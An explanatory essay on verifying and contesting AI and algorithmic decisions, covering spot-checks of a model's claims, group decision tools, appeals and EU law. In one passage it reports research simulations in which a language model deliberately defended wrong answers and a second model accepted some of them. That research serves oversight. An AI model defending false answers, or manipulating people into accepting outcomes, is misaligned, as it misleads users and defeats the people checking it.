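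Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, which is 0.99 here. Let *c* be the lowest probability that she carries it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most:

*q̄* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)

If she gets at least 90% of checks right, *q̄* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991. The chance that a false claim survives *n* checks is at most *q̄ⁿ*.

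| Checks passed | Highest chance that a schedule with a conflict gets this far |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 332 | 5% |

A few passed checks therefore prove almost nothing about whether a long schedule is sound. To limit the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, and checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. If only a fifth of her questions are drawn at random and the rest go to entries that look suspicious, she needs 1,663. Her follow-up questions may be very good at finding conflicts, but nobody can guarantee in advance how good.

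Extra checks also make a sound schedule more likely to be rejected, because one failed check is enough to reject it. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in one check in ten, a schedule with no conflicts has a 12% chance of passing 20 checks.

Random checks work much better when each one is likely to expose a fault. If 20 of the 100 requirements were broken, 16 passed checks would meet the same 5% limit. For some mathematical claims, a random check is likely to expose even a single error. Suppose a model outputs a table, *C*, as the product of two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*. The verifier picks a random list *t* of zeros and ones and compares *A(Bt)* with *Ct*, which takes much less work than multiplying *A* by *B*. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues assume, five passed checks reduce the risk of accepting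 a false answer to 3.3%.

The guarantee holds whatever strategy the model uses, but it depends on several conditions. The claim must be either true or false and stay the same throughout the review. The list of requirements must be complete, and the organiser must write it before the model can influence what she checks. The records must be reliable. The organiser must decide in advance how much evidence she needs, and her error rate must stay within the assumed limit even if the model presents accurate information in a confusing way.

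Lay users will often fail to meet these conditions. "This is the best trip for you" depends on the traveller's preferences, which Zhang and colleagues exclude. "This itinerary is possible" fits the conditions better, but she may not know that a transit visa belongs on the list of requirements, and randomly sampling from the list won't reveal that it's missing. If she relies on the assistant for the visa rules as well as the route, she has no independent record to compare with its answer. Asking it to explain a step may help her decide what to check, but the explanation alone isn't evidence.

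Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which a second language model questioned the first, without the prescribed random checks. When the first model deliberately defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, the second accepted 6% to 9% of them. One pair of models did worse on a harder exam, where the questioner accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones. These results don't test the mathematical guarantee, and people might do better or worse. But they show that an answer can pass a round of sensible-looking questions without being more likely to be true.

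An itinerary is much shorter than a conference schedule. It might have a dozen requirements, few enough to check every one. Software could compare the flight times, connections and visa rules with official sources, using a standard list so that the traveller doesn't have to think of the visa herself. It could then show her the few requirements that only she can confirm, such as "You have to stay in Lisbon until Sunday", which she could cross out.

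## Defending one's position in a group decision

Suppose two friends join the traveller on her trip to Lisbon, and the assistant has to find one route for all three. She can no longer expect the assistant to adopt her view just because she has corrected it. She has to check how it represents her, answer her friends' objections, and then accept or dispute a result that may go against her.

One common way to combine preferences is the Borda rule. Each person ranks the *m* options, and the option in position *k* gets *m* − *k* points. With three routes, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. The assistant can work out each ranking from the weight a person puts on cheapness:

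| Person | Weight on cheapness | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, as the assistant sees her | 0.70 | Two-stop | One-stop | Direct |
| Traveller, after she corrects it | 0.40 | Direct | One-stop | Two-stop |
| First friend | 0.55 | One-stop | Two-stop | Direct |
| Second friend | 0.70 | Two-stop | One-stop | Direct |

While the assistant has her preferences wrong, the two-stop route wins with 5 points, against 4 for the one-stop route and none for the direct flight. After she corrects it, the one-stop route wins with 4 points, against 3 for the two-stop route and 2 for the direct flight. Her correction changes everyone's route, but she still doesn't get the direct flight she wants. Her second friend loses his favourite route, so he has a reason to question whether her correction is honest.

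### Models that vote for people

In Pittsburgh, a charity called 412 Food Rescue passes surplus food from shops and canteens to other charities, and volunteers drive it there. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe a year in which staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations designed an algorithm to recommend recipients. None of them had a background in programming. The process had five steps:

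1. **Comparisons.** Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. Software learned how much weight the participant gave each factor.
2. **Rules.** Participants who wanted to go further wrote their own scoring rules, giving points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain the learned model.
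3. **Inspection.** Participants saw both models as graphs, without being told which was which, along with the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with their own answers. Each participant chose one model.
4. **Voting.** For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings.
5. **Explanation.** A member of staff sees the top 12 organisations, their scores and how each group of stakeholders ranked them, and makes the final choice.

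Of the 15 people who compared their two models, 10 chose the learned one and five chose their own rules. Some learned models contained rules that participants rejected, such as consistently favouring larger organisations. One volunteer had favoured large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others, and decided while writing rules that size shouldn't matter.

The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rules over a learned model, even though the rules matched 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. An employee of 412 Food Rescue chose her learned model. Her rules favoured poor areas, while her comparisons stressed travel time, and she thought the learned model better reflected what matters in practice. Software could not have made either choice for them, because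 both models came from the same person. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which presents an earlier version of the approach, warns that rushed or poorly informed answers can produce a poor model. The inspection step also guards against this problem.

Participants also decided how much weight each group should have. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The members of each group shared its votes equally. There were three staff and eight recipient organisations, so each employee's model had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient organisation's had three. Most participants thought this was right because the staff knew the whole operation.

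One volunteer found that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organisation less. She also couldn't tell whether other people had put as much thought into their models as she had. She could see the staff's priorities, but the process didn't require them to justify those priorities to her. One employee did question an assumption after seeing the models, because the volunteers cared less about travel time than she had expected.

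*WeBuildAI* reports a simulation on 1,760 past donations. The Gini coefficient for donations per organisation fell from 0.68 under the staff's decisions to 0.42 under the algorithm, food went to poorer areas, and the median trip became slightly shorter. However, the people who ate the food had no models and could not contest the algorithm, though they may well have gained from it. The staff of recipient organisations spoke for them.

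### Objecting through a mediator

The food charity's stakeholders could compare their models, but the process didn't ask them to answer one another's objections. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system built around objections. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement under ideal conditions for debate. A group of about five people discusses a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

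1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group. Another model predicts how each person would rank them, and a simulated election selects the most promising.
3. The participants rank the selected statements themselves.
4. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
5. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and critiques. The participants rank these, then choose between the best revised statement and the original winner.

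If the system mispredicts someone's ranking in the second step, her real ranking replaces the prediction in the third, but the mistake could still keep a statement she would have liked off the list.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In a comparison without critiques, participants preferred the machine's statement to one written by a human mediator 56% of the time, although the mediators were fellow participants with some training rather than professionals. In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine drafted some of the revised statements without using them. Groups ranked these statements below the ones that used the critiques.

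To find out whether minorities had influenced the text, Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated the minority's weight *w*:

statement's position = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position

The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority stood at 0 and the minority at 100, the statement would have moved from 29 to 36. So critique seems to let a minority change the statement modestly. But the measure only shows how far a statement leans towards the minority, and that could increase without the statement answering anyone's particular objection.

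Minorities won people over less often than majorities did. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group read and how far its members moved towards the majority, although a fluent machine can talk people out of their beliefs.

Private critiques spare people a confrontation, but also keep them from defending their positions directly. If the traveller's friend complained to the machine that the direct flight was extravagant, the traveller would see only the revised statement, so she couldn't tell him that she would lose a day's pay on the slower route.

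*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from Volpe, that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is a good answer when the group only has to produce a statement, but it helps less when the group has to make a shared decision, such as which flight three people will book together.

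It is also unclear whether minorities would do as well in much larger groups. Tessler and colleagues suggest that their method could in theory serve hundreds of people. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs. Every model was worse at representing people who thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that such summaries depend on the order of the contributions. These models summarised opinions without seeking each person's approval, so the findings don't contradict those from the Habermas Machine, but they are a reason not to extrapolate from its groups of five.

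One person among 1,000 would also struggle to find her own influence on a summary. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), which describes a method for dividing a budget, offers a partial solution. Each participant gets a receipt that shows how the algorithm spent her share of a virtual budget. A receipt for a group statement could list the sentences her opinion affected, or show that it affected none.

Critiques also take time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and return as a discussion evolves, and explores delegating this work to AI representatives. The food charity's models also save people this effort, but a model can't detect when an objection has changed the mind of the person it represents.

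### Accepting a decision one voted against

Political scientists use the term losers' consent for the willingness of people who lose a vote to accept the result as legitimate. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether hearing about other people's lives would increase it. An AI interviewer spoke with participants for 45 minutes about their backgrounds and views on work. A language model then picked out relevant experiences and predicted how strongly each person supported three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. It predicted people's stances correctly 82% of the time.

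A week later, participants voted on each proposal and saw a chart that placed the interviewees by predicted support. They had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high support, where they could read excerpts and hear recordings. Finally they saw the group's decision. An interviewed participant could check most of what the system held about her but change little of it:

| What she saw | What she could do about it |
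|---|---|
| Her predicted support | Correct it with a control labelled "Disagree with prediction?" |
| The summary of her life and the excerpts others would see | Check them, though the paper describes no way to edit or withdraw them |
| Her own vote | Cast it before seeing the profiles; some people later wanted to vote again |
| The group's decision | Rate it, with no way to repeal or amend it |

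The experiment randomly assigned 181 people in the United States to have the interview, the chart, both or neither. The decision always went against them because the researchers wanted to study people on the losing side. Among people who had not been interviewed, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations. The effect was 0.53 lower, or 0.18, among those who had been interviewed, even though the chart used their own words. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and took losing harder. The interview did make them feel more heard.

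The study measured feelings about fairness, and such feelings can be mistaken. The decisions were simulated, and the researchers chose which profiles to display so that average support matched the announced result. One participant had wondered whether the vote percentages were real. They were not, but hearing their own genuine recording on the chart reassured the participant. A company could use the same display to make people accept a rigged vote.

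### Questioning the facts behind a recommendation

Members of a group can disagree about facts as well as about what they want. The Gaia Network is a proposal to link many local models of the world so that each can use what the others have learned. Its developers present it as a more practical route to the goals of the Open Agency Architecture, and they built a prototype for farmers and land restoration projects. They want a farmer to be able to question both an assumption ("why this much soil carbon?") and a recommendation ("why soybeans and alfalfa instead of maize?").

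The farm's model would start from an estimate pooled across other models in the network and combine it with local evidence. In the simplest case, each figure counts in proportion to its precision *p*, which is 1 divided by its variance:

estimate = (*p*₁ × network's figure + *p*₂ × farm's figure) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

Suppose the network's figure is 2 tonnes of carbon per hectare, but the farmer's soil tests show 1 tonne. If both are equally precise, the new estimate is 1.5 tonnes. If her tests are three times as precise, it is 1.25 tonnes. She can challenge the assumption by supplying better measurements or by disputing how much weight the network's figure should get.

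Questioning the recommendation is a different task. The software would simulate maize and the crop it recommended, then compare their yields, risk of failure and long-term effect on the soil. The farmer might accept every figure and still choose maize because she has a loan to repay this autumn.

Under this design, farms would share their estimates but keep the underlying data private, so a user could learn that other farms had raised the carbon figure but not inspect their soil samples. The developers leave this problem of trust for later work.

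They have validated very little so far. They report that a pilot went well and that its users asked for a finished product, but they had not fully implemented or validated the network's trust models or its economics. They give only a heuristic argument that the network would converge on reliable estimates. The users' enthusiasm is also weak evidence that a farmer could spot a wrong carbon figure.

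### When organised groups flood the process

Any process that responds to challenges also gives an advantage to people who can produce many of them, for example by adding options. In the traveller's group, the one-stop route beat the two-stop route by 4 points to 3 under the Borda rule. If the second friend proposes two more two-stop routes that leave a few minutes later, and everyone ranks them just below the original, the original two-stop route wins by 9 points to 8, although nobody has changed their mind. The Habermas Machine uses a voting rule that similar statements cannot distort in this way, so its rule is a better choice than Borda wherever participants can add options.

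Lee and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for an individual to manipulate the food algorithm, because the same model votes on many unpredictable donations. This argument is convincing for someone who wants one particular delivery, but less so for a group whose interest is the same for every donation. Large food pantries, for example, could all weight size heavily and gain a little from every vote. Lee and colleagues want the question tested in real use.

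Giving each group a fixed share of the votes limits the damage new members can do. If 16 large pantries joined the eight recipient organisations, they would hold two thirds of the recipients' 24 votes, but the other groups would still have 76. However, somebody has to decide who belongs to which group, and fixed shares protect the advantage of whichever group already has the most votes.

Random selection protects against an organized lobby better than open participation does. Suppose 5% of a city's residents belong to a lobby. A random sample of 200 residents would include about ten of them. If 1,000 members and 200 other people filled in an open online form instead, the lobby would supply 83% of the answers. Tessler and colleagues used a randomly selected, representative sample of 200 people for a virtual citizens' assembly. But a resident with a serious objection would probably not be selected,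 so she would need another way to raise it.

None of these measures stops people from exaggerating. Because the Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their proportional weight after critiques, a participant who knew this might pretend to disagree with the majority. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be willing to contribute in good faith, which an organiser can encourage but not guarantee. The Gaia Network's developers hope to detect collusion between models, but they have not yet developed the mechanisms to do so.

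Organisers shouldn't treat coordination as abuse. The women near Chennai got their benefit cards only after they went to the district office together. A sensible rule would be to count people when the group votes and to judge objections by their content. If 412 Food Rescue receives the same letter about travel times from 400 people, it should answer the argument once, as carefully as if one person had sent it. If one food pantry shows that the algorithm has its opening hours wrong, the charity should correct them without asking how many others agree.

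## What happens to a challenge after it is made

The booking assistant can answer the traveller's objection in seconds, and if the answer is bad she can argue again. The lender that refused to let her pay for her flight in instalments is harder to reach. Its records show debt repayments of €700 a month, but she now pays only €400. To get the refusal reversed, she has to send the lender her evidence, and somebody with the power to act on it has to read it.

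The process for reviewing and contesting decisions can change after a system is in use, as it did for parking fines in Amsterdam. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024) describes the camera cars that the city and 12 other Dutch municipalities use to read number plates. If the software finds no permit and no payment within five minutes, an inspector looks at four photos and issues a fine unless there are exceptional circumstances. The city added the inspector after the cars were on the road, when it became clear that some drivers deserved an exemption, for instance because they were unloading. It also added a web page where drivers can see the photos and object.

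| What went wrong | Evidence that would show it | What the city should change |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread a number plate | The photo of the plate | The record, and the fine that followed from it |
| The driver was unloading a parcel | The photos or a delivery note | The fine alone, since the record is correct |
| The software can't recognise unloading | Similar objections from many drivers | The procedure for everyone |

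The city changed the procedure for everyone by adding an inspector, which also protects drivers who never object. The change matters most to people such as parcel deliverers and parents at school gates, who might otherwise have to contest the same kind of fine every week. They also need to know whether an objection pauses the payment deadline, because an unpaid fine can rise considerably.

### Getting a challenge to someone who can act on it

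In the submissions to the Australian government, Lyons and colleagues found four questions that a government or organisation has to settle first: what people can contest, who may contest it, who is accountable, and what kind of review a challenge gets.

Submitters agreed most on letting people contest decisions with a "significant" impact, but a consumer research centre asked who decides what is significant. A lender might regard refusing a €220 loan as trivial, while an applicant who needs the money for a flight to a job interview would not. The government's draft principle would have let people challenge the use or output of an algorithm. Many submitters wanted people to be able to challenge its design, training data and effects on groups as well, along with the role of human staff in the decision.

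Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, asks on what grounds someone can contest a decision if the algorithm followed the process its developers programmed. The traveller has this problem because the lender's software calculated correctly from a wrong number. Her challenge would fail if the lender checked only whether the software had worked.

Several submitters wanted lawyers, public bodies and groups of people to be able to bring challenges on behalf of those affected. The information commissioner in the state of Victoria would also allow challenges by people whom an algorithm may affect in future, so that they could object before anyone is harmed. One group of academics wanted accountability to rest with whoever has the power to fix the problem, which may be more than one organisation. For example, if the lender bought the traveller's record from a credit agency, the lender can approve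 her loan, but only the agency can stop the old debt from reaching the next lender.

The organisation that made a decision can usually reverse it fastest, though Adobe warned that running reviews could burden small businesses. An ombudsman, regulator or court is more independent, but courts are slow and expensive. The Law Council of Australia suggested that a private company should first handle a dispute itself, and that an independent regulator should take it on if that fails. For government decisions, the courts would be the last step. This order suits the traveller because a clerk could check her bank statement in minutes, and she would need the regulator only if the lender refused to look or never replied.

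Users who make a challenge risk getting no answer. Lyons and colleagues cite Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about the removal of their posts and accounts. Some platforms had no appeal process, and many of the 230 people who did appeal ran into difficulties, such as finding no instructions or never receiving an answer.

### What the reviewer can see and change

Reviewing a decision achieves little if the reviewer has only the information the software had. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed 19 papers on contestability and concluded that reviewers need the authority to change a decision and access to further information. They also need a record of the inputs, the rules and the state of the model at the time of the decision. Without that record, a lender that has updated its model since refusing a loan can't reproduce the decision under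 review.

An appeal can bring in new evidence, a new decision maker or both. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, described two versions to participants in an experiment. In one, a refused loan applicant could object and add information, and the same system would decide again. In the other, a different person would make a new decision from the original information.

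A loan applicant who was refused because her file lists the wrong repayment figure needs a reviewer who will accept new evidence, since the corrected figure would get her the loan. A new reviewer who saw only the original file would find the same wrong figure, €700, and probably refuse her again. A review of the original file would be more useful if her application had mentioned a signed contract and the software had ignored it. Applicants often can't tell which kind of mistake has occurred, so a lender should let them submit evidence to a new reviewer.

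*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) provides some evidence against the worry that human reviewers will simply follow the algorithm. In a field experiment in selective college admissions, two algorithmic scores disagreed about the same applicant, and reviewers saw one of them at random. Which score they saw made little difference to who got in, and they seemed to treat it as one input among many.

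This is encouraging, but these reviewers were making first decisions and could read the whole application. An inspector with four photos and a long queue has much less evidence to weigh against the software's conclusion. The experiment also couldn't show whether the reviewers were right, because there is no agreed answer on who deserves a place.

People generally prefer a human reviewer. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, suggest that this is because humans seem easier to influence, which gives people more control over the outcome. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. It is good for a reviewer to be swayed by evidence such as a bank statement, but if a confident manner sways the reviewer, appeals would favour people who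 argue well. Alfrink's group recommends comparing the performance of human and fully automated decisions, since human intervention can make results worse.

The traveller should get a reply that addresses what she sent. "We have reviewed your application and our decision stands" wouldn't tell her whether anyone had opened the bank statement. A useful reply would say that the lender had removed the old card debt, that her score was now high enough, and that it had approved the loan. If the lender still refused, it would have to explain why her evidence wasn't enough and where she could go next. Some submissions in Australia also called for compensation for any harm in the meantime, which for her could include a higher fare.

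### Features and practices of a contestable system

Alfrink's group combined the recommendations in the 19 papers into a framework with five features a system should have and six practices for the people who develop and run it. The examples below apply the features to the lender.

| Feature | What the lender could do |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | Run each decision through a second, independent system, and send disagreements to a person |
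| Interactive control over decisions | Let staff override the software, and let applicants add context |
| Explanations | Tell applicants how the decision came about, why the lender considers it right, and how to contest it |
| Human review and intervention requests | Let applicants discuss the refusal with someone who can reverse it |
| Tools for scrutiny | Publish how the system was built and how well it performs, so that outsiders can judge it as a whole |

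The six practices begin long before the first refusal:

1. **Safeguards set in advance.** The organisation assesses possible harms, and decides what people will be able to contest before it approves the system.
2. **Agonistic development.** "Agonistic" comes from a political theory that treats conflict as legitimate and lasting. Developers argue with affected people about which data to use and what to predict, without expecting everyone to agree.
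3. **Quality assurance during development.** They test for bias and collect feedback while there is still time and money to act on it.
4. **Quality assurance after deployment.** Operators monitor results for individuals and groups, and use appeals to find faults.
5. **Risk mitigation.** Staff and the public learn what the system can and can't do.
6. **Third-party oversight.** Outside bodies inspect the system, including parts that the organisation has a good reason to keep secret.

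The second practice has the most to offer someone who objects to more than her own result. An applicant can correct her repayments after a refusal, but she can hardly get the lender to reconsider whether months of work should count at all. People could raise that question in a consultation before launch. But Alfrink's group warns that a single consultation can become "participation theater", and that differences in power may keep people from affecting the design.

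The framework is a good checklist because it covers failures that an appeal form alone would miss. It does not establish that the features work, since many of the 19 papers proposed untested measures and Alfrink's group left testing of the framework to later work. The framework also assumes that a person has time to intervene, which probably rules out cases such as steering a self-driving car.

In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) designed an infographic for people who develop AI for the public sector. It shows, among other things, how requests for intervention and system monitoring can feed into policy and further development. In five workshops, 18 practitioners used it to redesign an existing public system and produced ten concept designs.

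The infographic presents public AI as an arena in which citizens and operators can openly oppose each other. The researchers chose a metaphor because practitioners may interpret a principle such as "allow human intervention" differently from the people who wrote it, and end up with the opposite of what was intended. They found two rival metaphors in the field, the Black Box and the Sovereign, so the arena didn't settle how everyone thinks about public AI. The workshops tested whether the infographic helps people produce designs. No citizen used those designs to dispute a real decision, so the workshops can't show whether contestation would increase a system's legitimacy over time, as one part of the infographic suggests.

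### When many people make the same challenge

Most appeal procedures handle one decision at a time, so an organisation can correct the same mistake repeatedly without looking for its cause. Alfrink's group suggests publishing appeals so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. Operators should also treat successful appeals as signs of a fault in the system.

Appeals are a poor measure of how common errors are. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal and 20 win. The lender could cite an error rate of 2% (20 of 1,000 refusals) and a critic could cite 40% (20 of 50 appeals), but neither figure accounts for wrong refusals among the 950 people who didn't appeal. If the lender reviewed a random 100 of those and found eight errors, it could estimate that 76 of the 950 were wrongly refused. Adding the 20 successful appeals gives about 96 wrong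 refusals, or roughly 10%.

The random check also finds people who would never have appealed. Once the traveller has shown that a closed credit card was still on her record, the lender could search for other closed cards from the same source. Retraining the model automatically on successful appeals, as some researchers have proposed, would be riskier. People who appeal probably have more time and confidence than those who don't, so the model might mostly learn to correct its mistakes about people like them.

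### Seeming fair and being right

People tend to rate a decision process as fairer if it includes an appeal. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional applicant whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The researchers varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether a member of staff checked uncertain decisions, and whether Kim could contest the refusal through one of two kinds of appeal or not at all. Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer than no appeal did, with no significant difference between them. The staff check had no detectable effect on perceived fairness.

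Participants also rated how much voice and influence Kim had, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| What Kim could do | Voice in the process | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask another person for a new decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Every average is below zero, so even with an appeal, people tended to think that Kim had little say. The appeals had by far the most effect on whether participants thought the decision could be corrected. Asking that is close to asking whether they had noticed the appeal in the description. An earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, found that none of its appeal designs made decisions seem fairer. An appeal can therefore improve people's opinion of a procedure, but not reliably.

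None of this shows that appeals lead to better decisions. Nobody in the loan experiment lodged an appeal, so the ratings did not depend on how the bank would have handled one. There was also no correct answer about whether Kim deserved the loan. Participants saw little difference between the two kinds of appeal, although only one of them would have corrected the traveller's record.

Whether appeals make decisions more accurate depends on who appeals and how well the reviewer tells good cases from bad ones. Let *W* be the number of wrong refusals and *R* the number of right ones. Among people whom the lender wrongly refused, a share *a* appeals and the reviewer overturns a share *r* of those appeals. Among people whom it rightly refused, the shares are *b* and *s*. The number of correct decisions then changes by:

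*W* × *a* × *r* − *R* × *b* × *s*

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If 30% of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and 70% of those appeals succeed, the reviewer corrects 21 errors. If 10% of the rightly refused applicants appeal and 20% of those appeals succeed, the reviewer creates 18 new errors, so appeals add three correct decisions overall. If the reviewer were more easily persuaded and granted 30% of the appeals from rightly refused applicants, there would be 27 new errors, and the lender would be less accurate than it was without appeals.

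A stricter standard of proof would reduce the new errors, but the reviewer would also correct fewer old ones. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable if a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval. Someone refused a benefit can lose their home, for instance, while a benefit paid in error costs the state a few hundred euros.

To measure any of this, researchers need to know which decisions were right. That is feasible for parking fines, where an independent panel could check the photos. It is harder for loans, because a lender can't see whether the people it rejected would have repaid. For college places, there may be no correct decision.

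### Which conclusions the law covers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is the best-known legal right to contest an algorithm's decision. Under it, people should not be subject to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as when the person consents or a contract requires the decision. In those two cases, people have the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance on the law suggests that the organisation has to review the decision internally, but doesn't specify how.

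If the lender's software refuses the traveller without human involvement, she has a fairly good claim under this article. Her claim is weaker if an employee makes the final decision. Alfrink's group points out that the two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because people design and operate every automated system, and an employee who sees only the software's output may add nothing to the decision.

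Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems, including ones that assess people for credit, and that decision significantly harms someone. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated. The person is entitled to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a new decision. The Act phases in its rules for high-risk systems, so the right may not apply yet.

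In the United States, the constitutional right to due process can give people a way to contest government decisions. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that states using algorithms had often violated this right. Some had not told people about a decision, or had not explained it or said how to appeal. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) uses a court case over EVAAS, software that scored schoolteachers in Houston, to show that people need enough information to challenge a decision meaningfully. People wronged by the government can sue, but many lack the money or time, or don't know they have the right.

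All these rights require a decision that somebody can identify. The booking assistant's guess that the traveller is short of money would probably not qualify, and neither would a list of flights that omits the direct one. If the assistant stores the guess in a note, the GDPR's separate right to correct inaccurate personal data may help. If a language model infers it afresh from her messages and never records it, she has no entry to correct and no decision letter to appeal against. The same is true of advice that changes with the topics a user has discussed. A lower salary recommendation could cost the user more than a parking fine, but she would not be told about it and would have no obvious grounds for a complaint.

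A law could cover some of these cases by requiring companies to test how their assistants treat different users, since such tests don't depend on anyone noticing an inference. Individuals would probably find a control in the interface more useful than a legal procedure. Many people who wouldn't file a complaint about a flight missing from their search results would press a button that repeats the search without their profile.

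### Can an appeal button excuse a bad system?

Critics of contestability worry that an appeal process can make an unacceptable system look respectable. A city that scores its residents for fraud could point to its objection form when asked whether it should be scoring them at all. Alfrink's group acknowledges that designers could also use such procedures to cover for their own negligence.

The loan experiment lends this worry some support. A sentence about an appeal made the procedure seem fairer, and an organisation can add that sentence without changing anything else. An appeal form can also narrow the objections people raise. In a preliminary study for the same experiment, 10 of 58 people said they would contest the bank's use of AI, which they could not do on a form that accepts only corrected information.

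Removing the appeals process would leave the algorithmic system in place. People who have been wrongly fined or falsely accused need help while the argument over abolishing the system continues, and their cases may become the best evidence for abolition. A record of 500 successful appeals is harder to dismiss than a general objection. Critics are right to object to appeals that can only change individual results, but this is a reason to widen the scope of appeals rather than remove them.

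Alfrink's group wants to prevent negligence by requiring organisations to account for the decisions that led to a dispute, including design choices. Such an account helps establish who made a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will switch the system off, which is what the critics are asking about.

Before launch, an organisation could commit to conditions for suspending its system. A city, for example, might promise to suspend its fraud scores if an outside body reviewed a random sample of its accusations and found that more than 5% were false. It would publish the results and let residents challenge the use of scoring as well as their own scores. A limit on errors still wouldn't satisfy someone who believes the city has no right to score residents, even accurately. The city council or a court should settle that question before the system starts, because a clerk who handles appeals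 doesn't have the power to decide it.
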